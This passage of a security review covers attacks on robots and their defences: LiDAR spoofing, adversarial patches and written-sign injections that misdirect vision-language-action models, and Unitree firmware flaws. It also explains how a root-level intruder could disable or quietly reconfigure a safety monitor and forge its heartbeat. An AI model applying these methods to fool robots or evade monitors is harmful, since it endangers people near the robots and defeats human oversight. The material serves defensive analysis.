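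CARLO's designers assumed an attacker who could add at most 200 points to a VLP-16. Sato and colleagues object that an attacker with 6,000 points can fill in the complete car, leaving none of the gaps that CARLO looks for. They raise the same objection to Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty region behind an object. They base the objection on the defences' assumptions, not on a measured failure. It also applies only to the VLP-16, the one sensor on which the team could draw complete shapes, so the checks may still be useful on newer LiDARs, where false objects are patchier. Neither check can help when an attack hides an object, because both examine only objects that the detector reports.

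Comparing scans over time is more useful there. Cars do not vanish between scans, so tracking software keeps tracking an object for a while after the detector loses it. Sato and colleagues think this is why the XT32 had no collisions in simulation, even though the attack could still hide a car from the detector in up to 32% of cases.

Suppose a LiDAR scans ten times a second and the tracker drops a car after ten missed scans in a row. If the attack hides the car in 32% of scans, independently each time, the chance of ten straight misses is 0.32¹⁰, or about 1 in 90,000. If it hides the car in 96% of scans, the chance is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the first figure is too low. Even so, tracking can turn a partly effective sensor defence into a good one, though it adds little against an attack that works almost every time. It also cannot track a person whom the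 detector never detected.

Flooding produces a speckled pattern of random points that rarely occurs naturally. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that vehicles detect this pattern and slow down in response. That would make collisions less likely, but it would also let an attacker slow or stop a robot at will.

### When a second sensor helps

A camera does not respond to false LiDAR echoes, so comparing the two sensors should expose many attacks. How much this helps depends on the fusion rule, which determines what the robot does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker deceives only the warehouse robot's LiDAR and the camera works perfectly:

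| Fusion rule | LiDAR misses a real person | LiDAR reports a false wall |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor reports an obstacle | Robot stops | Robot stops needlessly |
| Stop only if both report it | Robot drives on | Robot drives on, correctly |
| Trust the LiDAR | Robot drives on | Robot stops needlessly |
| Slow down if they disagree | Robot slows down | Robot slows down needlessly |

No rule in the table handles both attacks perfectly. The first rule is best for a robot that can safely stand still, since a needless stop is usually better than a collision. A third sensor, such as radar, would allow a majority vote that tolerates one spoofed sensor.

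Self-driving cars commonly rely on LiDAR because it measures distance precisely. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how a hidden object leads to a collision, and one of the conditions is that LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion. Adding a camera does little good if the software favours the LiDAR when the two disagree.

Fusion also fails where only one sensor covers an area. If the warehouse robot has a LiDAR that scans all around and a camera that faces forward, neither will detect a person at the robot's side who is hidden from the LiDAR. Darkness can also prevent the camera from detecting the person. Adding more LiDARs does not necessarily solve this, because engineers tend to give each its own area to avoid interference. Even if their areas overlapped, two units of the same model would share the same weaknesses.

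An attacker can also deceive several sensors at once. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues see no great technical obstacle to attacking several LiDARs simultaneously, and cameras can be fooled too, for example by printed patterns. Surve and colleagues found that researchers typically test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, so there is little evidence on how well fusion works against a coordinated attack. The two studies led by Sato did not compare collisions with and without a camera, so the benefit of fusion remains unmeasured even for an attack on a single sensor.

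Some defences compare LiDAR data with readings from sensors that are harder for an attacker to reach. Many robots find their position by matching LiDAR scans to a map, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack to mislead this kind of positioning during a long drive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made such attacks work in cities and indoors, where earlier versions had often failed because of the many distinctive features.

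Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with inertial sensors, which measure the robot's acceleration and rotation and take in no light. If the LiDAR shows the robot jumping 3 metres sideways but the inertial sensors register only steady forward motion, something is wrong. Nagata and colleagues report that this detects the attacks accurately and reduces the resulting position error. But inertial errors build up over time, so a false drift slow enough to resemble them would probably be harder to catch.

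### From cars to slower indoor robots

Indoor robots share the same basic weakness. In indoor tests by Sato and colleagues, false points replaced 93–99% of the VLP-16's real ones within the affected angle, at distances of 2 to 10 metres. The Intel RealSense L515, a small LiDAR with a range of 9 metres, lost 91% of its points to flooding despite its random timing. The Autoware crash is also relevant, because 5 km/h (about 1.4 metres per second) is a normal speed for a warehouse robot.

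Low speed makes the attacker's task easier because the attack can be shorter. The warehouse robot needs 0.86 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so an attacker who hides a person for the last metre, about two-thirds of a second, could cause a collision. Against the simulated car, the attack had to begin roughly 17 metres away to succeed every time, about a second and a half at 40 km/h. A slow robot also gives the attacker more time to aim. But a collision at walking speed usually does much less harm, and a bumper switch can stop the robot on contact.

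Indoor robots could use stronger fingerprints than cars because they need less range. By the 1/√*N* rule, a sensor with a 120-metre range could use up to 36 pulses per measurement and still see 20 metres. The extra pulses would make each measurement take longer, and none of the sensors tested so far gives up range for a stronger fingerprint in this way.

Simpler software may also change the outcome. Many self-driving cars brake for objects that a neural network recognises, whereas the fallback controller on Nesti and colleagues' rover stops for anything inside its inner zone. Flooding scatters false points at random distances. If 3,000 points were spread evenly over 150 metres, about 20 would fall within 1 metre of the robot, which would probably make such a controller stop. The attack that makes a car crash might therefore only halt the rover, unless its software deletes isolated points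 as noise. This prediction would need testing.

These studies also omit some types of sensor and robot. The nine LiDARs did not include the single-plane type on the TurtleBot3, or models that use 1,550-nanometre light, which is safer for the eyes and allows stronger pulses. The test vehicles did not include drones or walking robots, which cannot simply stop when their LiDAR fails, or robots driven by VLA models.

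## Adversarial patches and defences for camera-driven robots

VLA models take camera images as input, so an attacker can cause errors with a printed sheet of paper. An adversarial patch looks to a person like just a colourful sticker, but a computer has adjusted its pattern until a vision model tends to make mistakes when the patch is in view.

### Patches against VLA models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, and each group has a separately trained version of OpenVLA. The team ran every task 50 times. The simulated arm failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With the most effective adversarial patch, the arm failed in every run, even though the team had developed that patch using only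 one of the four versions.

The paper also reports a test of a patch on a real UR10e robot arm watched by a fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and moving objects, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time, and the arm moved erratically. Real arms sometimes fail without a patch, and the paper doesn't give this arm's failure rate without one, so it is hard to tell how many failures the patch caused.

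That attack required access to the whole model. The attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) required only the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The table shows how often three VLA models failed, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
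|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Two | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | Two | 15% | 19% | 46% |

The attack was less effective against the two-camera models, perhaps because the second view gave them more information. It may be weaker still in a real room, because the team pasted a separate patch into each camera's picture, whereas a single sticker would have to work from both angles.

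Patches made with only the base model, not the version fine-tuned for these tasks, did less damage, with failure rates of 75%, 30% and 24% for the three models. Later studies try to make attacks work with less knowledge of the target model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) looks for a single patch that works on several VLA models, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies natural-looking patches, including ones made by attackers who can observe only the model's movements. Keeping the model secret and relying on staff to notice an odd sticker are therefore unreliable defences.

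### Written signs

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how often written signs misdirect systems in which a vision-language model writes a decision and other software carries it out. Success rates were as high as 95.5% for drone object tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for choosing a drone landing site. On a small real vehicle, the highest success rate was at least 87%. In a simulated flight with two roofs, the drone always landed on the safe one when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

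Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but do not test any. A robot could obey only authenticated instructions, which might suit a household but not a street or a disaster zone. If it ignored all writing, it would miss a road worker's stop sign. They conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its mission and surroundings. This is closer to RoboGuard's approach than to the image defences below, which mostly look for unnatural patterns.

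### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a model attacked pictures during training so that it learns to disregard the patch. Xu and colleagues applied it to OpenVLA's vision encoder. If *E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* the new one, *x* a clean picture and *x*′ the same picture with a patch, training minimises the average of

*α*·‖*E*(*x*) − *E*₀(*x*)‖² + (1 − *α*)·‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*₀(*x*)‖²

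The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean pictures close to what it was. The second moves its output on patched pictures towards the output for the clean version. The team set *α* to 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight. They kept changing the patch during training and restarted it from random noise every 1,000 rounds, so that the encoder would not memorise one pattern.

The new encoder fits into OpenVLA without retraining the rest of the model, and it should add no delay while the robot works. The table gives average failure rates in simulation.

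| Condition | Original encoder | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100% | 65.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' patch, aimed at the direction of movement | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' patch, aimed at the largest possible error | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The loss on clean pictures is small, and the training helped against two kinds of patch it had not included. But under attack, the robot still failed about two-thirds of the time or more. On the long tasks, it failed in 91% of runs with Xu and colleagues' patch and in 49% without a patch.

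These figures may also be too favourable, because the paper does not report whether the test patches were made against the trained encoder. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, would make a new patch against that encoder. If the test patches were made against the original encoder, a new patch would probably do more damage.

Varied training data might also help. Both teams noticed that their patches resembled parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has learned to focus too much on robot arms because one appears in nearly every training picture. They think π0 resisted the patches better because its original training included pictures from a camera on the wrist. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways.

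### Compressing or cleaning the picture

The simplest way to remove an attack from an image is to compress the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can disrupt an attack made of faint noise spread over the whole image. A patch is more visible and probably survives compression better. Wang and colleagues tested their patches against four existing defences, including JPEG compression, and the patches defeated most of them.

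Other methods try to find the patch and cover it. PAD looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the image, outlines them with a separate model and blacks them out. APEX fills the suspicious region with generated background. The evaluations of both measured how well a vision model recognised the cleaned image, which does not show whether a robot could still pick up an object.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, designed a cleaning method for VLA models that needs no extra training. It uses the model's attention, a map of how much weight the model gives to each part of the picture. The method works in three stages:

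1. RECLAIM looks for places that hold the model's attention for a long time, as patches tend to do. The robot's own arm does this too, so RECLAIM calculates from the joint angles where the arm is in the picture and discounts attention there.
2. It selects up to five suspicious regions and tries nine edits on each, such as greying the region out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next movement. A different type of edit must also leave the model attending to the rest of the scene in much the same way.
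3. It keeps the best edit while the robot moves and repeats the full search every 20 movements. If no edit passes the checks, it leaves the picture alone.

The table shows the results for OpenVLA on all four groups of tasks, under the attack that aims for the largest possible error.

| Defence | Successful runs under attack | Average time per movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.27 s |
| PAD | 40.8% | 2.42 s |
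| RECLAIM | 52.9% | 0.55 s |

OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of runs with no patch and no defence, so RECLAIM reversed about three-quarters of the drop the attack caused. Zhu and colleagues tested APEX on only two of the groups, where it succeeded in 47.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for RECLAIM. APEX took more than 6 seconds per movement.

RECLAIM takes 0.26 seconds for most movements but 5.9 seconds for each full search, so its average time does not show how long the pauses are. A simulator pauses until the search finishes, but a person walking past a real robot would keep moving. A patch that comes into view just after a search can affect the next 19 movements before RECLAIM searches again.

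On clean pictures, turning RECLAIM on hardly changed the overall success rate (68.8% to 67.5%), but success on the long tasks fell from 50% to 30% (10 to 6 of 20 runs). That drop could be chance, but success on the long tasks also fell, from 32 to 17 of 60 runs, when the picture contained a harmless grey square. The loss therefore looks real, and it could matter in a warehouse full of labels and stickers.

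RECLAIM also raised success to between 38% and 55% against three other kinds of patch. It barely helped a second VLA model, NORA, which succeeded in 37.1% of attacked runs without the defence and 40.1% with it. This gain of three percentage points is weak support for using RECLAIM on different models, though Zhu and colleagues cite it for that purpose.

The RECLAIM evaluation used only patches prepared in advance and did not test an adaptive attacker. A patch that misled the model without attracting unusual attention could escape the first stage, so the 52.9% figure is weak evidence of how RECLAIM would perform against an opponent who has studied it.

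### Certified masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever the attacker knows. PatchCleanser provides such a proof for image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "cup" or "person". It covers part of the picture with a blank mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

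For a picture *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* mask positions along each axis, the mask moves in steps of

*s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1)/*k*⌉

and has to be *m* = *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. With *n* = 224, *p* = 32 and *k* = 6, the step is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 pixels and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

If the model gives the same label to all 36 masked pictures, PatchCleanser returns that label. If some labels differ from the majority, it takes each picture with a minority label and adds a second mask in each position in turn. It returns a minority label only if that label stays the same under every second mask. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

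The proof holds even if the attacker knows the method, and requires only that the model label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose a patch makes the model label a person as a box, and a first mask that misses the patch yields "box". One of the second masks will hide the patch, the model will then output "person", and PatchCleanser will reject "box". If the first mask hides the patch, the model will output "person" under every second mask, and PatchCleanser will keep that label.

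The condition fails when the masks hide the object the model needs to recognise. One 64-pixel mask covers about 8% of the picture and two cover up to 16%, which may be enough to hide a small cup. Hiding the object can also cause errors on clean pictures. The guarantee applies only to one patch of the assumed size. The patches in the tests by Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues were 50 pixels wide. To cover those, the masks would need to be 79 pixels wide, and two of them could hide a quarter of the picture.

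Speed is another problem. If one call to the model takes 50 milliseconds, 36 calls take 1.8 seconds. In that time, a planner that should send 20 commands a second would miss 36, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 2.7 metres. OpenVLA took 265 milliseconds per movement in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so 36 calls would take about 9.5 seconds. Each picture that produces a dissenting result requires up to 36 more calls.

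Running the masked pictures in parallel would shorten the delay, if the robot had enough computing power. Using fewer masks would also shorten it, but they would have to be larger. Three positions per axis need only 9 calls, or 0.45 seconds at 50 milliseconds each, but each mask is then 96 pixels wide and hides 18% of the picture.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues compared their defence with a certified one, so their studies do not show how masking would perform on the same robot tasks. Burbano and colleagues suggest that provable defences might also work against written signs, since a mask can cover a sign. The sign would have to look small enough in the picture.

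### From one label to a whole task

Even a fast version of PatchCleanser would not guarantee that a robot arm completes its task. Its proof relies on labels that agree exactly, whereas a VLA model might move the hand 2.0 centimetres to the left under one mask and 2.3 under another. OpenVLA rounds each part of a movement to one of 256 values, which could serve as labels, but a harmless shift to the neighbouring value would then count as a disagreement. An engineer could allow small differences, but would have to prove that they are harmless at that moment, because a few millimetres matter much more when the gripper closes than in mid-air.

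PatchCleanser's guarantee covers one picture at a time. Suppose a task takes 220 movements, each based on one picture, and 99% of pictures meet PatchCleanser's condition, independently of each other. The chance that all 220 pictures are protected is 0.99²²⁰, or about 11%. The robot's success rate could be higher, because it may complete the task despite a few wrong movements, but the other 89% of runs have no guarantee.

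Independence is itself doubtful, because one wrong movement can lead to pictures from which the model has never learned to continue.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how long a patch's effects last. They let a patch act on OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, removed it and checked whether the robot could still finish its task in the remaining time. For comparison, they disturbed the robot's movements by the same amount without a patch, either in a new random direction each time or always in the same direction. The table gives the share of long tasks that the robot still completed, with time measured from when the patch began to measurably affect the robot's movements.

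| Disturbance removed after | Adversarial patch | Random directions | One fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2.0 s | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Even a perfect cleaning method would have come too late for almost two-thirds of these runs if it started after two seconds. Equally large errors without a patch did much less harm, so the size of the errors does not explain this. The patch apparently drives the robot into situations that are especially hard to recover from, such as when it has knocked the object out of reach.

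Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on for the VLA model on situations that arise during an attack. With the patch still in view, the add-on raised recovery on long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4% when it took over after 0.4 seconds, but helped much less when it took over later. The researchers chose when to switch to the add-on. A real robot would need a failure detector such as SAFE to trigger the switch within a fraction of a second.

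### Tests on physical robots

Xu and colleagues' adversarial training, RECLAIM and Wu and colleagues' recovery add-on all date from 2025 or 2026, and their developers tested them only in simulation. Attack research is further ahead because it has already reached real robots. *CHAI* reports attacks on a UR10e arm and a vehicle. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a separate team, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), reduced the success of real robots with patches based on only the first part of a run. Surve and colleagues found a similar gap across robot learning, where attacks were well documented but few studies offered defences.

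It is hard to predict how well the three defences would work on a real robot. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the patch stays at the same place in the picture. A printed patch's apparent size and angle change as the camera moves, and its colours change with the light. These changes may weaken the patch, but they could also make it harder for RECLAIM to keep the right region covered.

Until such tests exist, a robot with a VLA model needs written limits on its movements and a distance sensor that can stop it, because a printed pattern does not change the distance the sensor measures.

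## Unitree robots: which defences reached products on sale

Robot buyers get the defences the manufacturer installed and usually cannot add others to the built-in software. Several researchers have taken apart robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, so more is publicly known about its robots than about most others. Unitree sells the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids. The G1 costs about $20,000 and weighs about 41 kilograms, and many of its buyers are laboratories and universities.

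All these robots run firmware (built-in software) that Unitree developed from the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the flaw catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. A flaw in one model may therefore exist in others.

### Protected settings and open camera pictures

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, September 2025) assesses the security of the Unitree G1. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots, and is also one of the developers of SROS2.

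He found more protection than he had expected from a commercial robot. The G1 generates new passwords each time it starts, encrypts its reports to Unitree and encrypts its configuration files in two layers. He could not break the inner layer, which depends on identifiers in the robot's hardware. He rated the robot B+ and called its security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot to date.

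That grade is hard to reconcile with his other findings. His comparison table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, but the outer layer of its encryption uses the same key on every unit. Every program on the robot could read a private key for Unitree's cloud service. The robot's chat program did not check its server's certificate, so it could not have detected a fake server.

The G1 also ran ROS 2 Foxy, which had lost support in May 2023. Deng and colleagues found flaws in SROS2 in Foxy and two other releases, but those flaws hardly mattered here because Unitree had encrypted its own settings but not the G1's DDS traffic. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), reports that anyone listening on the same local network could collect data from the microphones, camera and LiDAR.

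The assessment also accuses the G1 of covert surveillance, but the evidence for this is weaker. The robot reported to Unitree's servers every five minutes without asking its owner. The messages that Mayoral-Vilches captured contained battery voltages, joint positions and lists of running programs. He gives sustained data rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second to two servers, but he also counted only about 215 kilobytes in ten minutes, an average of 0.003 megabits per second. Ten minutes of speech would have needed 600 kilobytes, even compressed to 8 kilobits per second. According to the companion paper, the researchers could not confirm that sound or pictures left the robot.

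### From one shared key to a missing ownership check

Most of the flaws that researchers found in Unitree robots are ordinary software errors. Unlike the prompt attacks on the Go2, these errors don't require an attacker to fool the robot's AI.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the flaw they call UniPwn on 20 September 2025. It affects the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on their Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 as affected, and the companion paper adds the R1. Unitree had given all these robots the same Bluetooth key. Their software also handled Wi-Fi settings unsafely, so part of the text could run as a command with root access. A hijacked robot could attack other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range.

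Two flaws in the Go2 followed in February 2026. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found them in a robot they had bought themselves. The Go2 lets its owner store small programs and start them from a handheld controller. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-27509* (NVD, 2026), the robot did not authenticate DDS participants or check their permissions on the topic for these programs. Anyone on the local network could therefore plant a program, which ran with root access when the operator pressed a button. This affected firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 and version 1.1.11 of the EDU model. Laflamme demonstrated the second flaw, CVE-2026-27510, on version 1.1.11. The robot accepted programs from the phone app even if somebody had altered the app's stored data.

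Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU and published two more flaws on 27 August 2026. The first let anyone on the robot's network run programs with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes it to three weaknesses:

- A bridge between the robot's remote connection and its DDS network did not check who was using it.
- Every program on the robot could read a secret key.
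- The AI chatbot accepted uploaded files without confining them to their proper folder.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, could be exploited over Bluetooth. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* attributes it to both missing authentication and a program that wrote more data than it had reserved memory for.

Each G1 apparently had its own Bluetooth key by then, an improvement on the shared key of 2025. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of this key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The encryption worked as intended, but *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the service decrypted the key for any logged-in Unitree account without checking whether the account belonged to the robot's owner.

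According to the Russian magazine Xakep, Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with hardware revision V1.0 and found them in firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The catalogue entries cover all versions up to 1.5.2, so older firmware may also be vulnerable. Laflamme showed that one hijacked G1 could take over another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

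### Unitree's repairs

On 29 September 2025, nine days after the UniPwn disclosure, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) reported on an investigation by Benn Jordan that included running arbitrary commands through the Wi-Fi password. Without the robot's firmware version, it is hard to tell whether Unitree's fix failed or was never installed on that robot.

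Unitree responded better in 2026. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him a $5,000 bounty for the two G1 flaws. Laflamme praised the company's cooperation. The check protected all G1s at once because owners did not have to install anything. But anyone who had already obtained a robot's key still had it, and an attacker with access to the owner's account could still get it.

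The errors on the robot itself needed new firmware. In *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), The Hacker News could not verify any fixed version at the time of the disclosure. By 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) had cited Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. He had not tested it himself, and this small news site is weak evidence for a repair on which the owners' safety depends.

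INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that attackers can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates, apparently for every model on sale in February 2026. They could then alter an update and re-encrypt it so that a robot would accept it. At the time, nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered update onto a robot. A digital signature would protect updates better, because the robot needs only a public key to check it and the private key can stay with Unitree.

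### Which defence would have stopped which flaw

The answers in this table follow from the published descriptions of the flaws. Nobody has tested them on a Unitree robot with SROS2 turned on.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Would SROS2 have stopped it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, 2025 | All robots can share a key, and Wi-Fi settings are harmless | No | One key per robot, and checks on the text |
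| Go2 programs sent over DDS | Everyone on the network may send programs | Yes, if the sender has no credentials | DDS Security |
| Go2 programs from the phone app | The owner's app sends only safe programs | No | Running these programs without root access |
| G1 chatbot upload | Anyone who reaches the bridge may use it | Partly | A login for the bridge, and checks on file names |
| G1 Bluetooth key | Any account may have any robot's key | No | An ownership check, and memory limits |
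| Firmware updates | Only Unitree can make an update | No | Signed updates |

SROS2 protects only DDS traffic. It could have kept outsiders from planting programs on the Go2 over the network and prevented the eavesdropping on the G1's camera and microphones. But the G1's bridge would have been a DDS participant with a valid certificate, so SROS2 would have helped against the attack through the bridge only if Unitree had denied the bridge permission to publish on the topics the attack used.

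Owners cannot easily turn on SROS2 themselves, because securing only their own planner would cut it off from Unitree's unsecured motion software. Unitree has to issue certificates to its own programs. Owners can still put the robot on a separate network, as Mayoral-Vilches recommends, which limits who can reach its DDS traffic but does not protect against an attack over Bluetooth.

A runtime monitor such as ROSMonitoring would not have prevented any of these takeovers, because it checks messages such as velocity commands, and an intruder can gain root access without moving the robot. It could have limited what the robot did next, but only if the intruder could not turn the monitor off. Hardened perception would not have helped either, since none of the flaws involved a deceptive image or a false laser echo.

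### What an intruder can do with root access

Linux normally separates programs with file permissions. These can stop the camera driver from reading the planner's private key, but they do not restrict the root account, which administrators use to repair and update the whole system.

An intruder with root access to the warehouse robot can copy the planner's key and use it to send velocity commands as the planner. The motor controller would accept them, as it does commands from a hijacked planner, because it identifies the planner only by that key.

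Encrypting the key file helps little, because the robot has to unlock the file on its own at every start. Whatever unlocks it must also be on the robot, where the intruder can find it. A security chip can hold a key that nobody can copy, but the intruder can still use the chip to sign commands. Once the owner regains control of the robot, the intruder can no longer use the key, whereas a copied key would have to be replaced.

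TLS 1.3 encryption did not stop Mayoral-Vilches from reading the reports his G1 sent to Unitree either. He had taken control of the robot, so he could copy each message just before the robot encrypted it.

An intruder with root access can stop a monitor that runs on the same computer. To stay hidden, the intruder could instead leave it running and raise its speed limit from 0.5 to 5 metres per second. If the motor controller expected a regular message confirming that the monitor was working, the intruder could send that message with the monitor's own key. On the G1, the attack reaches the computer that controls the camera, the speaker and the motors. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, lists possible consequences that include replacing the AI models, tampering with perception and disabling collision detection. Hardening a model against adversarial patches would offer no protection if the intruder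 replaced the model. At that point, only checks on isolated hardware could still be trusted.

### Similar weaknesses in other robots

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of the Go2, argues that the robot's weaknesses reflect problems common to mobile robots rather than specific to one manufacturer. Studying one product cannot establish that, but tests of other robots partly support it.

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI agent called CAI to look for flaws in three consumer robots. They reported 38:

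| Robot | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | All robots shared the same cloud login, which exposed 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Anyone within Bluetooth range could send it commands |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | It accepted motor commands without authentication |

The lawnmower ran ROS 2 Humble, a much newer release than the G1's, but an open debugging service gave anyone on its network root access without a password.

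The study's list of flaws is more convincing than its claims about AI, because manufacturers and other researchers can check the flaws. The researchers say that finding them would previously have taken months of specialised research, but they also report that a separate human team obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. A person supervised CAI throughout, and the researchers did not time the tests under controlled conditions. They also judged the severity of the flaws themselves, and did not confirm two of the exoskeleton's flaws with a working attack. Alias Robotics develops CAI and employs most of the team, so it benefits if manufacturers conclude that they need AI tools for defence. Laflamme was an external collaborator, so this study and the Unitree disclosures are not fully independent. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, also had funding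 from a grant to Alias Robotics.

Modern Robotics & A.I. describes two further cases. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, but the certificate's permissions were so broad that one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. This is the same mistake as an overly broad permissions file in SROS2. The manufacturer fixed it in its cloud service in July 2026. The Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras and steer it without a login. INCIBE knew of no fix for this flaw.

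The same article reports on a database of published flaws, which a hacker group launched in December 2026 with help from the security firm VicOne. Of its 255 records on robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only about half of the 255 (127) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records on AI software. These are shares of known flaws, so they do not show what proportion of robots on sale are vulnerable. Some manufacturers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it.

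### Scores, surveys and the use of SROS2

Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoid robots (Pepper, Digit and the G1 EDU). They compared every attack in their review with every defence and weighted the results by risk, which gave scores from 39.9% to 79.5%. A score of 79.5% means that a robot has many of the defences they assessed, not that it would withstand 79.5% of attacks. The paper appeared before the UniPwn disclosure. Mayoral-Vilches objects that such frameworks rest on too little evidence from real robots. The missing ownership check supports him, because only someone who tried the cloud service with the wrong account would have noticed it.

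*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reviews 130 publications and compares six commercial robot-dog platforms. It assesses the platforms only from public documents and known flaws, so the comparison favours manufacturers whose products nobody has examined. It classes only 15 sources as peer-reviewed work with tests on four-legged robots, and much of the other evidence comes from cars, drones and industrial machines.

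Sabouri also rated defences by technology readiness, on a scale from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use. Defences for communication reached 7 to 9, while those for perception and the operator reached only 3 to 5. Immature technology therefore does not explain Unitree's shared Bluetooth key, and Boston Dynamics already gave each Spot robot its own key.

Speed is a more plausible reason for leaving DDS traffic unencrypted. A walking robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri. In the two-board test by Brodie and colleagues, encryption added about 0.155 milliseconds to each update, which would be about 15% of the one-millisecond cycle at the fastest rate. But the G1 can already pass fast data between programs through shared memory instead of the network. Unitree could probably leave that internal traffic unencrypted and still protect the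 camera pictures and commands that cross the network.

It is unclear how many developers turn on SROS2. The survey of ROS users cited in *SROS2* measured investment in security rather than use of the tools. SROS2 is free, so developers can use it without investing anything, and a developer who bought a firewall would count as having invested. Counting ROS 2 robots would not answer the question either, because a robot can run ROS 2 with all its security features off, as the G1 does.

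### What European law and international standards require

Most of the European rules that would have covered these flaws did not yet apply in December 2026. The dates below come from the laws as adopted, with a later correction to the Machinery Regulation included.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty most relevant to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure design and security updates |
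| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Attacks must not make a machine dangerous |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, voluntary | Security of industrial robots where it affects safety |
| IEC 62443 | Published in parts, voluntary | Secure development, components and networks |

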